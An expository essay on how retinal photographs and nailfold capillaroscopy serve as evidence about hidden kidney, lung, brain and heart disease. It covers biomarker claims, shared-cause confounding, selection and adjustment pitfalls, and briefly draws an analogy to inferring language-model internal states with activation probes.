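# Retinal and nailfold imaging as evidence about hidden organs, and what their validation implies for inferring the internal states of AI models

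## Retinal and nailfold imaging and the organs they stand for

Retinal imaging and nailfold capillaroscopy are two methods of examining small blood vessels in a living person from outside the body. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, lies behind transparent parts of the eye, so a camera can photograph its arteries and veins through the pupil. The nailfold is the strip of skin at the base of the fingernail, where the outermost capillaries lie almost flat under the surface and can be seen individually with a microscope. Doctors use both sites to diagnose diseases of the eye and skin, and also to judge the condition of vessels in the kidney, heart, lung and brain that they cannot easily see. Using the eye this way has been called oculomics since 2020, but the idea is much older. Richard Bright connected loss of vision with kidney disease in 1836 (Irodi, Wang and colleagues,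 *Evolution of Oculomics*, 2026).

An image used in this way is a readout, meaning something researchers can measure easily. The condition of the kidney or the lung is the hidden state, which they want to know but can't observe directly. To find out whether a readout tracks a hidden state, researchers compare it with a reference standard, which is the most direct measurement of that state they can get, such as a piece of kidney examined under a microscope. Age, high blood pressure and high blood glucose damage vessels in many organs at once, so measurements of the eye and the kidney can correlate even if the eye image adds no information beyond the patient's age and blood pressure. Researchers who study language models face a similar problem when they infer what happens inside a model from the text it produces.

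### What the images show

A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the retina. It shows the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye and the blood vessels enter; the macula, the area of sharp central vision; and the branching arteries and veins. *Regional Patterns in Retinal Microvascular Network Geometry in Health and Disease* reports that the largest vessels at the edge of the disc are about 99 micrometres across, and the smallest that the camera detects near the macula, some five branchings later, are about 21. Capillaries are narrower still, and a fundus photograph does not show them.

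The simplest measurement from the photograph is vessel width. Software traces the vessels and averages their width separately for arterioles, the small arteries that feed the capillaries, and venules, the small veins that drain them. Large population studies have linked narrower arterioles and wider venules to a higher risk of later hypertension, stroke and heart disease. The software can also score how much the vessels twist (tortuosity) and how densely their branches fill the picture (fractal dimension). However, the widths are measured in pixels, and a pixel has no fixed physical size. Avitabile, Toro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* that the camera's optics, the length of the eyeball and the centring of the picture all affect the result.

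The other main quantity is a retinopathy grade. Retinopathy is visible damage to the retina from diseased small vessels: microaneurysms (tiny pouches in capillary walls), haemorrhages, exudates (deposits left by leaking vessels) and, in advanced diabetes, fragile new vessels. For diabetes, clinicians usually grade the eye on a five-step scale, from no visible lesion, through microaneurysms alone, to the growth of new vessels. For hypertension, Keith and Wagener produced a grading in 1939 that correlated with death from cardiovascular disease, but it proved hard to reproduce. Irodi and colleagues report that when later doctors applied it to patients with mild to moderate hypertension, readings varied by 10 to 42 per cent within and between observers.

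Optical coherence tomography (OCT) sends near-infrared light into the retina and works out the depth of each reflection to build a cross-section with micrometre resolution. It mainly measures the thickness of layers such as the retinal nerve fibre layer, whose fibres run to the optic nerve, so plain OCT provides more evidence about nerve tissue than about vessels. OCT angiography (OCTA) adds the vessels without injected dye. The machine scans the same spot several times in quick succession, and the software maps where the signal changes between scans because blood cells are moving. From this map it computes capillary density, here the share of the area that vessels occupy. Avitabile and colleagues stress that the map records motion and not blood flow itself. Very slow flow can fall below the detection threshold, which makes a capillary that still carries blood appear to be missing.

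Nailfold capillaroscopy needs simpler equipment than retinal imaging. In the protocol described in *Peripheral Microangiopathy in Patients with Precapillary Pulmonary Hypertension* (Arvanitaki, Giannakoulas and colleagues, 2020), the patient rests for 15 minutes in a room at 22 to 23 °C, because cold narrows the skin's vessels. An examiner then films at least two adjacent one-millimetre fields on each of the eight fingers, excluding the thumbs, at 200-fold magnification. A healthy nailfold shows a row of slim hairpin loops. Capillary density is the number of loops per millimetre in the first row, usually about seven or more in healthy adults. Loops between 20 and 50 micrometres wide are ectasias, and evenly enlarged loops wider than 50 are giant capillaries. Microhaemorrhages, small bleeds beside the loops, appear as dark spots. The method's clinical use is best established in systemic sclerosis,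 an autoimmune disease that scars the skin and internal organs. Arvanitaki and colleagues wanted to know whether nailfold changes also track disease of the lung's arteries. They excluded patients with diabetes or uncontrolled hypertension, either of which can alter the finger's capillaries by itself.

### Why the organs are hard to examine

The kidney filters blood through about a million glomeruli, knots of capillaries that routine scans do not resolve. The reference standard is a biopsy, in which a doctor uses ultrasound to guide a spring-loaded needle into the kidney and removes a thin core of tissue containing perhaps a few dozen glomeruli at best. The needle always cuts blood vessels, so some bleeding is inevitable. *Major complications of percutaneous native and transplant kidney biopsy* (Geddes, Bell and colleagues, 2025) analysed every biopsy that Scotland's nine adult kidney centres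 reported over ten years. Among 6,167 biopsies of patients' own kidneys, 2.1 per cent led to a major complication, most often a bleed that doctors had to stop by blocking an artery, and nine patients (0.15 per cent) died. A meta-analysis of 118,000 biopsies, cited in *Percutaneous Kidney Biopsy*, gives a lower death rate of 0.03 to 0.06 per cent. The Scottish figure covers a whole country, but nine deaths is a small number from which to estimate a rate. Either risk is acceptable for a patient who needs a diagnosis but hard to justify in a healthy volunteer, so biopsy evidence comes mostly from people who are already ill.

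For the lung, the usual reference standard is right heart catheterisation. A doctor threads a thin tube through a vein and the right side of the heart into the pulmonary artery. There it measures the mean pressure, the "wedge" pressure (an estimate of the pressure on the far side of the lung) and the blood flow. Resistance follows by division:

resistance = (mean pulmonary artery pressure − wedge pressure) / blood flow

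A mean pressure of 50 mmHg, a wedge pressure of 10 and a flow of 4 litres a minute give a resistance of 10 Wood units. Arvanitaki and colleagues used the 2015 European definition, which set the threshold for disease of the lung's own arteries at a mean pressure of 25 mmHg and a resistance of 3 units. The 2022 guidelines lowered both thresholds, so some patients changed category although their lungs had not changed. The catheter measures the combined effect of all the small vessels on pressure and flow, but cannot show any individual vessel. On the risks to patients, *The uses of right heart catheterization in cardio-pulmonary disease* cites a series of 7,218 procedures with serious adverse events in 1.1 per cent and four deaths (0.055 per cent). That series dates from 2006, before ultrasound guidance for reaching the vein became common.

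Coronary angiography, the standard X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, shows vessels 0.5 to 5 millimetres wide, according to *Coronary microcirculatory dysfunction after percutaneous coronary intervention*. Cardiologists assess smaller vessels by testing their function. They increase blood flow with a drug, then divide the increased flow velocity by the resting velocity to get the coronary flow reserve. *Impaired Coronary Microcirculation and Myocardial Systolic Function* treats a ratio above 2.5 as normal and one below 2.0 as a sign of small-vessel disease. The most precise versions of the test require a wire inside a coronary artery.

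The brain poses a different difficulty. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is safe, but Mooldijk and Ikram (2024) explain in *Cerebral Small Vessel Disease in Population-Based Research* that ordinary MRI shows scars in the brain tissue, such as white matter lesions and small cavities, rather than the vessels that presumably caused them. The scars are late and permanent, while much of the earlier injury may be reversible and leave no trace on the scan. Scanners with a field strength of 7 tesla, rather than the usual 1.5 or 3, can show some of the small arteries that penetrate the brain, but they are expensive and slow. Studies that validate retinal photographs "against the brain" have therefore nearly always validated them against damage to brain tissue.

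### The case for a window, and the anatomy against it

The argument for examining the eye to learn about other organs starts with embryology. The retina grows out of the diencephalon, part of the embryonic forebrain, and remains brain tissue in most respects that matter here. Its inner vessels, like the brain's, have tight junctions, seals between neighbouring cells that keep most substances in the blood from leaking out. The retinal vessels branch from the internal carotid artery, which also feeds much of the brain. *The Underutilized Ocular Fundus in Emergency Departments* adds that end arteries supply both the retina and the brain. These arteries have no side connections, so a blockage starves the tissue beyond it. The vessels are also comparable in size. Those in a fundus photograph fall within the range that Mooldijk and Ikram give for the brain's small vessels, 5 micrometres to 2 millimetres,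 and the smallest arteries of the heart are likewise under 100 micrometres wide.

The kidney resembles the retina in a different way. Abbas, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Review of Small Vessel Disease Manifestation*, compare the glomerulus with the outer layers of the retina. In both places, blood runs through capillaries with small pores, then meets a membrane that contains the same types of collagen, then a layer of cells that controls what passes. Inherited faults in that collagen cause Alport syndrome, which damages both kidneys and eyes. Some inherited small-vessel diseases also affect the brain, retina and kidney in the same patient. These cases show that one process can reach several organs. But they are rare, and a gene that every cell carries links the organs much more tightly than decades of slightly raised blood pressure do.

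The remaining argument, which probably covers most patients, is common exposure. The eye, brain and kidney receive the same blood, with the same glucose and at much the same arterial pressure, so damage in one is more likely to be accompanied by damage in the others. But this shared cause can produce the whole correlation by itself.

Several anatomical facts weaken the case. The part of the eye that resembles the glomerulus belongs to the choroid, the vascular layer behind the retina, but researchers use fundus photographs to measure the retinal vessels. The two circulations are separate. The choroid provides about 65 per cent of the retina's supply and the retinal vessels about 35, according to Inamullah, Razzak and Jameel (2025) in *The Eye as a Window to Systemic Health*. The retinal vessels also have sealed walls, whereas the kidney's filtering capillaries have pores. *Aging in Ocular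 Blood Vessels* notes that the retinal circulation lacks the cross-connections and capillary sphincters of peripheral vessel beds. This makes it more like the brain's circulation and less like the skin's. The lung's arteries belong to a separate, low-pressure circuit, so ordinary high blood pressure does not act on them directly. The argument from common exposure therefore hardly applies to the lung, and the link between nailfold and lung must have another cause, such as an autoimmune attack on vessels in general.

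Local control matters as much as structure. The retina adjusts the width of its vessels to keep its own blood flow steady, so a normal width may mean that stress is low or that the retina has compensated for high stress. Flickering light normally widens retinal vessels. In an experiment by Pemp and colleagues, cited by Avitabile and colleagues, it widened them less in people with type 1 diabetes, mild hypertension or high cholesterol. An artery in the arm also widened less than normal when blood flow through it rose. But the two responses correlated only weakly, so a person's eye was a poor guide to the same person's arm even though both were abnormal on average. Mooldijk and Ikram, who regard retinal imaging as useful, also warn that retinal vessels "may only partly reflect cerebral small vessels". On anatomy alone, the window claim is strongest for the brain, weaker for the kidney and heart,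 and weakest for the lung.

### Oculomics in 2025 and 2026

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Oculomics*, attribute the field's rapid growth to better cameras, large studies that link eye images to health records, and artificial intelligence that analyses the images. Deep-learning programs, which learn from the images which patterns matter, can estimate a person's age, sex and blood pressure from a fundus photograph. Reviewers disagree about how useful this is for medicine. Agrawal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, call the retinal vessels a direct window on the body's vascular health that can often reveal risk before serious symptoms. Avitabile and colleagues, writing three months later, find no support for "a universal ocular surrogate for systemic disease". They cite a study of people with diabetes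 in which a profile of the retinal vessels improved the prediction of hypertension but added little to the prediction of cardiovascular or kidney disease.

Current practice fits the cautious reading better. Irodi and colleagues note that most findings remain experimental and outside routine care. Xu and Trucco (2026), in *The eye as a digital biomarker*, observe that retinal AI has largely stayed within retrospective studies, which analyse existing images and records. *Oculomics and the NHS* calls for prospective studies in Britain's National Health Service, first to establish whether a positive prediction benefits the patient.

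### Measures of agreement

Studies that compare a readout with a reference standard can report its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. In an example from the review of right heart catheterisation, researchers tried to distinguish healthy people from patients whose lung pressure rises abnormally during exercise. Pressure and resistance together had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 1.0, so they flagged 93 of every 100 patients and no healthy people. Pressure alone had a similar sensitivity but a specificity of 0.77, which means 23 false alarms in every 100 healthy people.

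Both numbers depend on the cutoff between normal and abnormal, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

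Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 through 0 to 1. Four imaginary patients might have 9, 8, 6 and 5 nailfold capillaries per millimetre and lung pressures of 25, 40, 35 and 60 mmHg, respectively. Patients with fewer capillaries generally have higher pressure, and the correlation is −0.81. Squaring it gives about 0.65, which means that a straight line based on capillary density accounts for about 65 per cent of the variation in pressure. A correlation of 0.3, a respectable result in this literature, accounts for 9 per cent.

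Abbas and colleagues cite a study of 1,684 people in which 22.9 per cent of those with retinopathy had white matter lesions in the brain, against 9.9 per cent of those without retinopathy. The odds of having lesions were 22.9 to 77.1 in the first group and 9.9 to 90.1 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.7. The published odds ratio is 2.5, probably because the researchers adjusted for age and other risk factors. Its 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is 1.5 to 4.0. The association is solid, but more than three quarters of the people with retinopathy had no such lesions.

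### Language models, activations and probes

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software cuts the input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Dozens of layers of arithmetic transform these lists, and the last layer produces the probabilities from which the program picks the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Anyone who has the model on their own machine can record all of them as often as they like without risk, which no doctor can do with a kidney. But the numbers are unlabelled. A pathologist can recognise a scarred glomerulus on sight, whereas nobody can tell from looking at 4,000 numbers whether the model represents a statement as false.

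An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads such a property off the activations. To build one, researchers run the model on, for example, a thousand true and a thousand false statements, record the list of activations *a* for each, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·a + b* is high for false statements and low for true ones. They then check the probe on statements that were not used to fit it, usually by measuring its AUC. With an output test, researchers infer the model's hidden state only from what the model says or does, for example by asking it whether a statement is true or whether the present conversation looks like a test. (Machine-learning papers often use "hidden state" more narrowly, to mean the activations themselves.) The model's answer then corresponds to the retinal photograph, and the probe is the nearest thing to a biopsy. The probe is a less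 secure reference standard than a biopsy, because a high AUC shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the model uses that information when it writes its answer, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

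## Three claims a readout can support, and what a shared cause does to each

A doctor who finds haemorrhages in the retina of a patient with diabetes might conclude that the patient's kidneys are already scarred, that they will fail within ten years, or that a drug which clears the retina is also protecting the kidneys. Each conclusion needs different evidence, and a study can establish one without establishing the other two.

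The US Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health share a vocabulary for such claims, called BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools). It defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease process or a response to treatment. The width of a retinal vessel and the number of capillaries in a nailfold are both biomarkers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) classifies biomarkers by their use, and three of its categories match the doctor's three conclusions.

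### Diagnostic, prognostic and surrogate claims

A diagnostic biomarker detects or confirms a disease that is present now. Researchers support a diagnostic claim by checking the readout against a reference standard measured at about the same time.

A prognostic biomarker indicates how likely people who already have a disease are to experience a clinical event, a recurrence or a worsening. The glossary uses a separate term, susceptibility/risk biomarker, for people with no apparent disease. Much oculomics research involves broadly healthy volunteers, so its predictions of stroke or heart attack strictly belong in the risk category. To test either kind of prediction, researchers must take the measurement, wait, and record who has the predicted outcome.

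A surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" in a clinical trial. Calling a readout a surrogate endpoint is the most demanding of the three claims, because it concerns what happens when somebody intervenes. According to the same group's chapter *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), validation generally requires a clear mechanism and, in most cases, several randomised trials in which the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. Observational studies alone generally cannot validate a surrogate. The glossary's definition also requires more than the doctor's third conclusion. If the retina and the kidney tissue both improve under treatment, the photograph has tracked the organ, but researchers must still show that the better tissue keeps patients off dialysis.

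One measurement can support more than one claim. HbA1c, the share of a patient's haemoglobin that has glucose attached, reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months. Doctors use it to diagnose type 2 diabetes, and American regulators also accept a reduction in HbA1c as a validated surrogate for fewer small-vessel complications of diabetes. Validation applies to a stated context of use, meaning a particular purpose and way of using the measurement, so whether retinal imaging is validated depends on what it is used for and how.

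### Four structures behind one correlation

Most studies of readouts begin with a correlation. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that when two events occur together more often than chance would predict, either one causes the other or some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is tainted on 10 per cent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when the food is tainted and 0.1 when it is not. So when the man is ill, the probability that the woman is also ill is 0.43, against 0.17 on an average night. A manager who knows nothing about the food can therefore use his illness to help predict hers. But if the manager knows that the food was untainted, the woman's risk is 0.1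 whether or not the man is ill. Reichenbach said that the food "screens off" one illness from the other.

His principle gives three possible structures for the eye and the kidney. In the first, the kidney's condition affects the retina, for instance because failing kidneys raise blood pressure. The photograph is then evidence about the kidney, so the diagnostic claim holds. The prognostic claim holds as far as the kidney's present condition determines its future. The surrogate claim also requires that the treatment affect the retina only through the kidney. Laser surgery that seals leaking retinal vessels fails this requirement, because it improves the photograph without changing the kidney.

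A readout can also be a cause of the hidden state. High blood pressure, which any arm cuff can measure, injures kidneys, whereas nobody supposes that a narrow vessel in the eye does. A readout of this kind supports the prognostic claim, and it is the best candidate for a surrogate because changing it changes the organ. Blood pressure is on the Working Group's list of validated surrogates for stroke, heart attack and death. It is weaker for diagnosis because damage takes years to follow, so a patient whose pressure rose recently may still have healthy kidneys.

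With a shared cause, high blood pressure or glucose damages both the eye and the hidden organ, and neither organ affects the other. There is good evidence for half of this structure, that the shared cause damages the eye. It comes from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants as a natural experiment. People receive their variants at conception, before diet or illness can have any influence, so if carriers of pressure-raising variants have sparser retinal vessels, the higher pressure is probably the reason. *Deep Learning of the Retina Enables Phenome- and Genome-Wide Analyses* found this pattern in UK Biobank, a large British study that links volunteers' genes, images and health records. Each 10 mmHg of genetically higher systolic pressure was associated with a vessel density 0.09 standard deviations lower.

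Ortín Vela, Beyeler and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypic and genetic characteristics of retinal vascular parameters*, ran the test in both directions on 17 measurements from nearly 72,000 participants. Blood pressure and body mass index affected many of the measurements. In the other direction, only one effect on these risk factors remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A low ratio of arteriole width to venule width appeared to raise blood pressure. The eye itself is unlikely to cause this. The variants may narrow small arteries throughout the body, and this narrowing would be a shared cause of the higher blood pressure and the low ratio in the eye. The method also can't rule out variants that affect two traits by separate routes.

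The remaining structure, selection, is not one of Reichenbach's three, and it produces a correlation that exists only in the sample. For example, retinal disease and kidney disease might be unrelated in a group of 1,200 people, with 300 in each of the four possible combinations. If a study recruits everyone with both diseases as typical patients, everyone with neither as healthy controls, and a third of those with just one, the correlation among the 800 recruits is 0.5. A diagnostic or prognostic rule based on that correlation would work only for people recruited in the same way, and the correlation would give no support to the surrogate claim.

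Selection can also hide a real correlation, and in kidney research it probably does. Doctors are more likely to biopsy a patient with diabetes if the retina is clean, because this suggests that something other than diabetes is harming the kidney. Both *ACSL4 predicts rapid kidney function decline in patients with diabetic kidney disease* and *Clinicopathological features of diabetic and nondiabetic renal diseases* list the absence of retinopathy among the reasons for biopsy. Suppose doctors biopsied everyone in the imaginary population except two thirds of the people with both diseases. The correlation among biopsied patients would be −0.25, although the true correlation is zero. *Kidney Biopsy in Type 2 Diabetic Patients* names differences in the reasons for biopsy as probably the most important source of the wide disagreement between studies.

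Filtering photographs by quality can also change who remains in the sample. Ortín Vela and colleagues discarded the worst quarter of their photographs and found that stricter filtering lowered the rate of disease among the people who remained. They suggest that some diseases thin the visible vessels, which lowers the photograph's quality score.

### A shared cause in numbers

A small model makes it possible to check each claim exactly. Let U be a person's accumulated exposure to high blood pressure and glucose, S a score for retinal damage and H a score for kidney damage:

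S = U + e1
H = U + e2

e1 stands for everything that affects only the retinal score, including measurement error, and e2 is the equivalent for the kidney score. U, e1 and e2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The two scores share only U, so their covariance is 1. Each score has a variance of 2, so the correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. Among people with the same U, only e1 and e2 vary, so the correlation is zero.

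The correlation of 0.5 is useful for prediction even though neither organ affects the other. The best guess of a person's kidney score is half the retinal score, so a patient with S = 2 gets a guess of H = 1. The guess is rough, with a typical error of 1.22, compared with 1.41 when guessing zero for everybody without seeing the photograph. But it is right on average, and will remain so while the population stays the same. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, make the same point with yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smoking causes both.

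The guess is much less reliable for a patient about whom the doctor knows more. Take two patients who both have S = 2. One has had high blood pressure for decades, with U = 2, and the other has had almost no exposure, with U = 0 and a high e1. The best guesses for their kidneys are 2 and 0. The guess of 1 is the average over everyone with that photograph, and it fits neither patient. Once the doctor knows U, the photograph does not improve the guess, so in prediction research its added value is said to be zero.

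If the kidney also affects the eye, S = U + 0.5H + e1. Among people with equal U, the covariance of S and H is then 0.5, the variance of S is 1.25 and that of H is 1. The correlation within U is 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, so the photograph has added value. The overall correlation rises to 0.76, but we can't infer the new link from this figure, because the original model also gives 0.76 if the variance of U is about 3.1. We can distinguish the two models only by comparing people with equal U.

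Bashir and colleagues define a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it. The models also differ under this test. The table gives the average changes in S and H when a treatment lowers one quantity by one unit and affects nothing else directly.

| Treatment lowers | Shared cause only | Shared cause, and kidney affects eye |
|---|---|---|
| U by 1 | S −1, H −1 | S −1.5, H −1 |
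| S by 1 | S −1, H 0 | S −1, H 0 |
| H by 1 | S 0, H −1 | S −0.5, H −1 |

A drug that improves the retina directly does nothing for the kidney in either model. The biostatistician Thomas Fleming described a similar real case in a talk printed in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Pregnant women with HIV who have fewer CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are much more likely to pass the virus to the child. Raising the mother's CD4 count with interleukin-2 late in pregnancy had no effect on transmission, because the count is not part of the mechanism. Fleming concluded that correlation is enough to detect disease and predict its course, but a surrogate must lie on the causal pathway of the disease.

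The top row of the table shows an exception to his rule. If a treatment works only by lowering U, both scores fall together, and the photograph tracks the kidney even though the retina is not on any causal pathway to it. This exception is narrow because researchers would have to know beforehand that the drug has no other effect on either organ, which is much of what the trial is meant to find out. A drug that lowers U by 1 and also harms the kidney directly by 1.5 improves S by 1 and worsens H by 0.5, an instance of the surrogate paradox. Statistical tests such as Prentice's criteria, which require the readout to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, are meant to exclude such cases. The model also assumes that damage is reversible. If the retina recovers when pressure falls but scarred glomeruli do not, even a treatment that acts only on U will improve S more than H.

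### Transfer to a new population

The correlation of 0.5 depends on how much U varies among the people in the study. In a clinic that sees both healthy adults and patients with long-standing diabetes, the variance of U might be 4, and the correlation is then 4/5, or 0.8. Among healthy volunteers of similar age, the variance might be 0.25, and the correlation is then 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The biology is identical in all three groups. A high correlation may therefore reflect a wide mix of patients rather than a close link between the organs.

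The prediction rule changes as well. A retinal score of 2 implies a kidney score of 1 in the original population, 1.6 in the mixed clinic and 0.4 among the volunteers. The rule also changes when the average shifts. In a clinic for older patients, the mean of U might rise to 3 while its variance stays at 1. A retinal score of 2 would then be below average, but the best guess for the kidney score would be 2.5. A doctor who applied the old rule would guess 1 and miss most of the damage.

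van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out which measures of accuracy should survive such a move. Case-mix is the make-up of the patient population, and van Amsterdam defines a shift in it as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism from cause to effect stays the same. The analysis separates discrimination, which sensitivity, specificity and AUC measure, from calibration, which is whether 10 per cent of the people given a 10 per cent risk turn out to have the disease.

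If the disease causes the readout, a new population may have a different proportion of sick people, but the disease affects the readout in the same way. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC therefore carry over, but calibration does not. If the readout causes the disease, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC changes. If a shared cause produces both, none of these measures is guaranteed to carry over. In the numerical model, moving to the mixed clinic changes both the average kidney score at a given retinal score and the average retinal score at a given kidney score.

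Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The change in AUC between the original study and the later validation had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models, which mostly predict from causes, as for diagnostic models, which mostly predict from effects. The difference is in the predicted direction, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. Sensitivity and specificity are also less stable in practice than the simple version of the theory implies. In systematic reviews, both vary with how common the disease is, and van Amsterdam suggests that many diagnostic models predict from causes such as age as well as from effects of the disease.

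A test can keep the same sensitivity and specificity in a new setting and still give mostly false alarms if the disease is rarer there. Suppose a retinal test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. In a kidney clinic where 30 per cent of patients have the disease, 1,000 tests give 240 true alarms and 70 false ones, so 77 per cent of the alarms are correct. At an optician's where 2 per cent of customers have the disease, 1,000 tests give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent are correct. The Working Group's chapter *Diagnostic Biomarker* (2016) therefore calls on developers to evaluate a test for the population in which doctors will use it.

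### When adjustment misleads

Researchers can adjust for a shared cause by comparing people with equal U or including U in a regression. This works in the model because U is known exactly. Real studies may have only blood pressure from a single visit and blood glucose from a single sample to stand in for decades of exposure.

Suppose researchers measure U with an independent error of variance 1, so that the measurement's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from U, is 0.5. Adjusting for this measurement lowers the correlation between S and H from 0.5 to 0.33, whereas adjusting for U itself would lower it to zero. At a reliability of 0.8, the remaining correlation is still 0.17. Researchers who found this remaining correlation would report that the retina adds information beyond blood pressure, although it adds only a second noisy measurement of the same exposure.

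In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated a case in which hot weather raises both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Over 120 simulated days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced the correlation to 0.33, while adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02. Across 10,000 simulations, adjusting for the ratings left a statistically significant false link 92 per cent of the time. Large samples make the problem worse because even a tiny remaining correlation can be statistically significant. With 30,000 people, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a false finding of added value occurs 25 per cent of the time instead of the nominal 5.

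Westfall and Yarkoni also found that the error rate was highest at moderate reliability, which seemed to mean that a moderately reliable measurement of the shared cause could be worse than a very poor one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) traced this result to an assumption that the predictor and the shared cause are measured equally reliably. When their reliabilities can differ, measuring the shared cause better always shrinks the spurious association that remains after adjustment.

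In the UK Biobank analysis of vessel density, sparser retinal vessels predicted later hypertension even after adjustment for systolic and diastolic pressure. This may be because the retina carries early information about hypertension. But blood pressure also varies with posture, stress and time of day, and a retina shaped by years of pressure could predict a later diagnosis simply because it averages out that variation. That could help a clinic that has only one cuff reading, but it would not show that the vessels carry information beyond blood pressure itself. This problem is smaller for age and sex, which deep-learning models can also estimate from the retina, because they are recorded with little error.

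Adjustment can also remove a real link, which epidemiologists call over-adjustment. In the model where the kidney contributes 0.5H to the retinal score, that whole contribution could come through current blood pressure, with the damaged kidney raising the pressure and the pressure damaging the retina. Adjusting for past exposure U would then correctly leave a correlation of 0.45. If the researchers also adjust for current pressure, the correlation drops to zero, and they will conclude that the photograph carries no information of its own about the kidney, even though the kidney is causing part of what they see.

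Over-adjustment can strengthen or reverse a result, although researchers often assume it can only weaken one. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null*. In their simulation, education raises the risk of breast cancer through several routes and lowers it through one, because educated women smoke less. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective route and raises the estimate to 13 points. The same could happen with retinal vessels if kidney disease widened some of them directly but narrowed them through blood pressure.

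Researchers cannot tell from correlations alone whether blood pressure is a shared cause or an intermediate step. Zoh and colleagues point out that reversing a single arrow in the causal diagram turns the first into the second and leaves every correlation between the variables unchanged. Researchers need other evidence, such as blood pressure measured before the kidney disease began, or experiments. In diabetes, blood pressure is probably both, since it damages the kidney and rises as the kidney fails. Adjusting for an early measurement is then safer than adjusting for a current one.

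### When the shared cause is the disease

In systemic sclerosis, the shared cause is what the doctor wants to detect, although these definitions treat it as a nuisance. The autoimmune process that damages the finger's capillaries can also damage the lung's arteries, and that process is the disease. So even if nailfold and lung correlate only because of systemic sclerosis, that is no objection to using the nailfold to detect the disease.

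The definitions can handle this case if the doctor first names the hidden state to be inferred. In the numerical model, let U be the autoimmune process, S the nailfold score and H the lung score. The nailfold is still limited evidence about the lung, since S and H have a correlation of 0.5, which falls to zero among patients whose disease is equally active. It is better evidence about the autoimmune process, because U affects S directly and their correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. When U is the target, adjusting for it would be a mistake, because that removes the variation the doctor wants to detect. The surrogate claim also changes, since a drug that calms the autoimmune process should improve the nailfold. But a patient can have a badly damaged nailfold and healthy lungs, so evidence for the claim about the disease does not carry over to the claim about the organ.

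The definitions are harder to apply when researchers can measure U only through its effects, as is often the case with "systemic small-vessel disease". van Amsterdam notes that a disease may be an abstraction, and its diagnosis a combination of effects of some underlying process. If doctors define the disease partly by the state of the retina, the retina will detect it by definition. A third readout lets researchers estimate the correlation between S and the unseen U. If a skin measurement T also equals U plus its own independent term, all three pairs correlate at 0.5, and the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 0.5) = 0.71. This calculation assumes that the three separate terms are independent, and three readouts are too few to check that. If smoking also affected the retina and the skin but not the kidney, the estimate would be too high.

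The Working Group accepts that a biomarker may be "the disease itself", as with the decline of kidney function in chronic kidney disease. Such a biomarker can count as a validated surrogate, sometimes without extensive clinical evidence. No retinal or nailfold measurement has this status for the kidney or the lung, because these measurements are taken from other organs.

In diabetes, the interpretation of a result depends on which hidden state the readout is meant to reveal. In the UK Biobank analysis, people with sparser retinal vessels were more likely to develop type 2 diabetes later, but the association was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for HbA1c at the start of the study. If high glucose is a shared cause of both, the retinal photograph added no detectable predictive value beyond HbA1c, and a clinic that already measures HbA1c has little reason to photograph the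 eye to predict diabetes. But doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, and a raised value below the diagnostic threshold is an early stage of the same disease. If a researcher wants to know whether the retina reflects early diabetes, adjusting for HbA1c removes the condition that the photograph was supposed to detect.

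## Agreement with the organ itself: retinopathy and kidney biopsy

Diabetic kidney disease is one of the few conditions in which researchers can compare findings in the eye with tissue from the hidden organ. Doctors often need to know whether diabetes or another disease is damaging a patient's kidneys, so hospitals have records of thousands of people who had both an eye examination and a kidney biopsy.

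### Diabetic damage in the retina and the glomerulus

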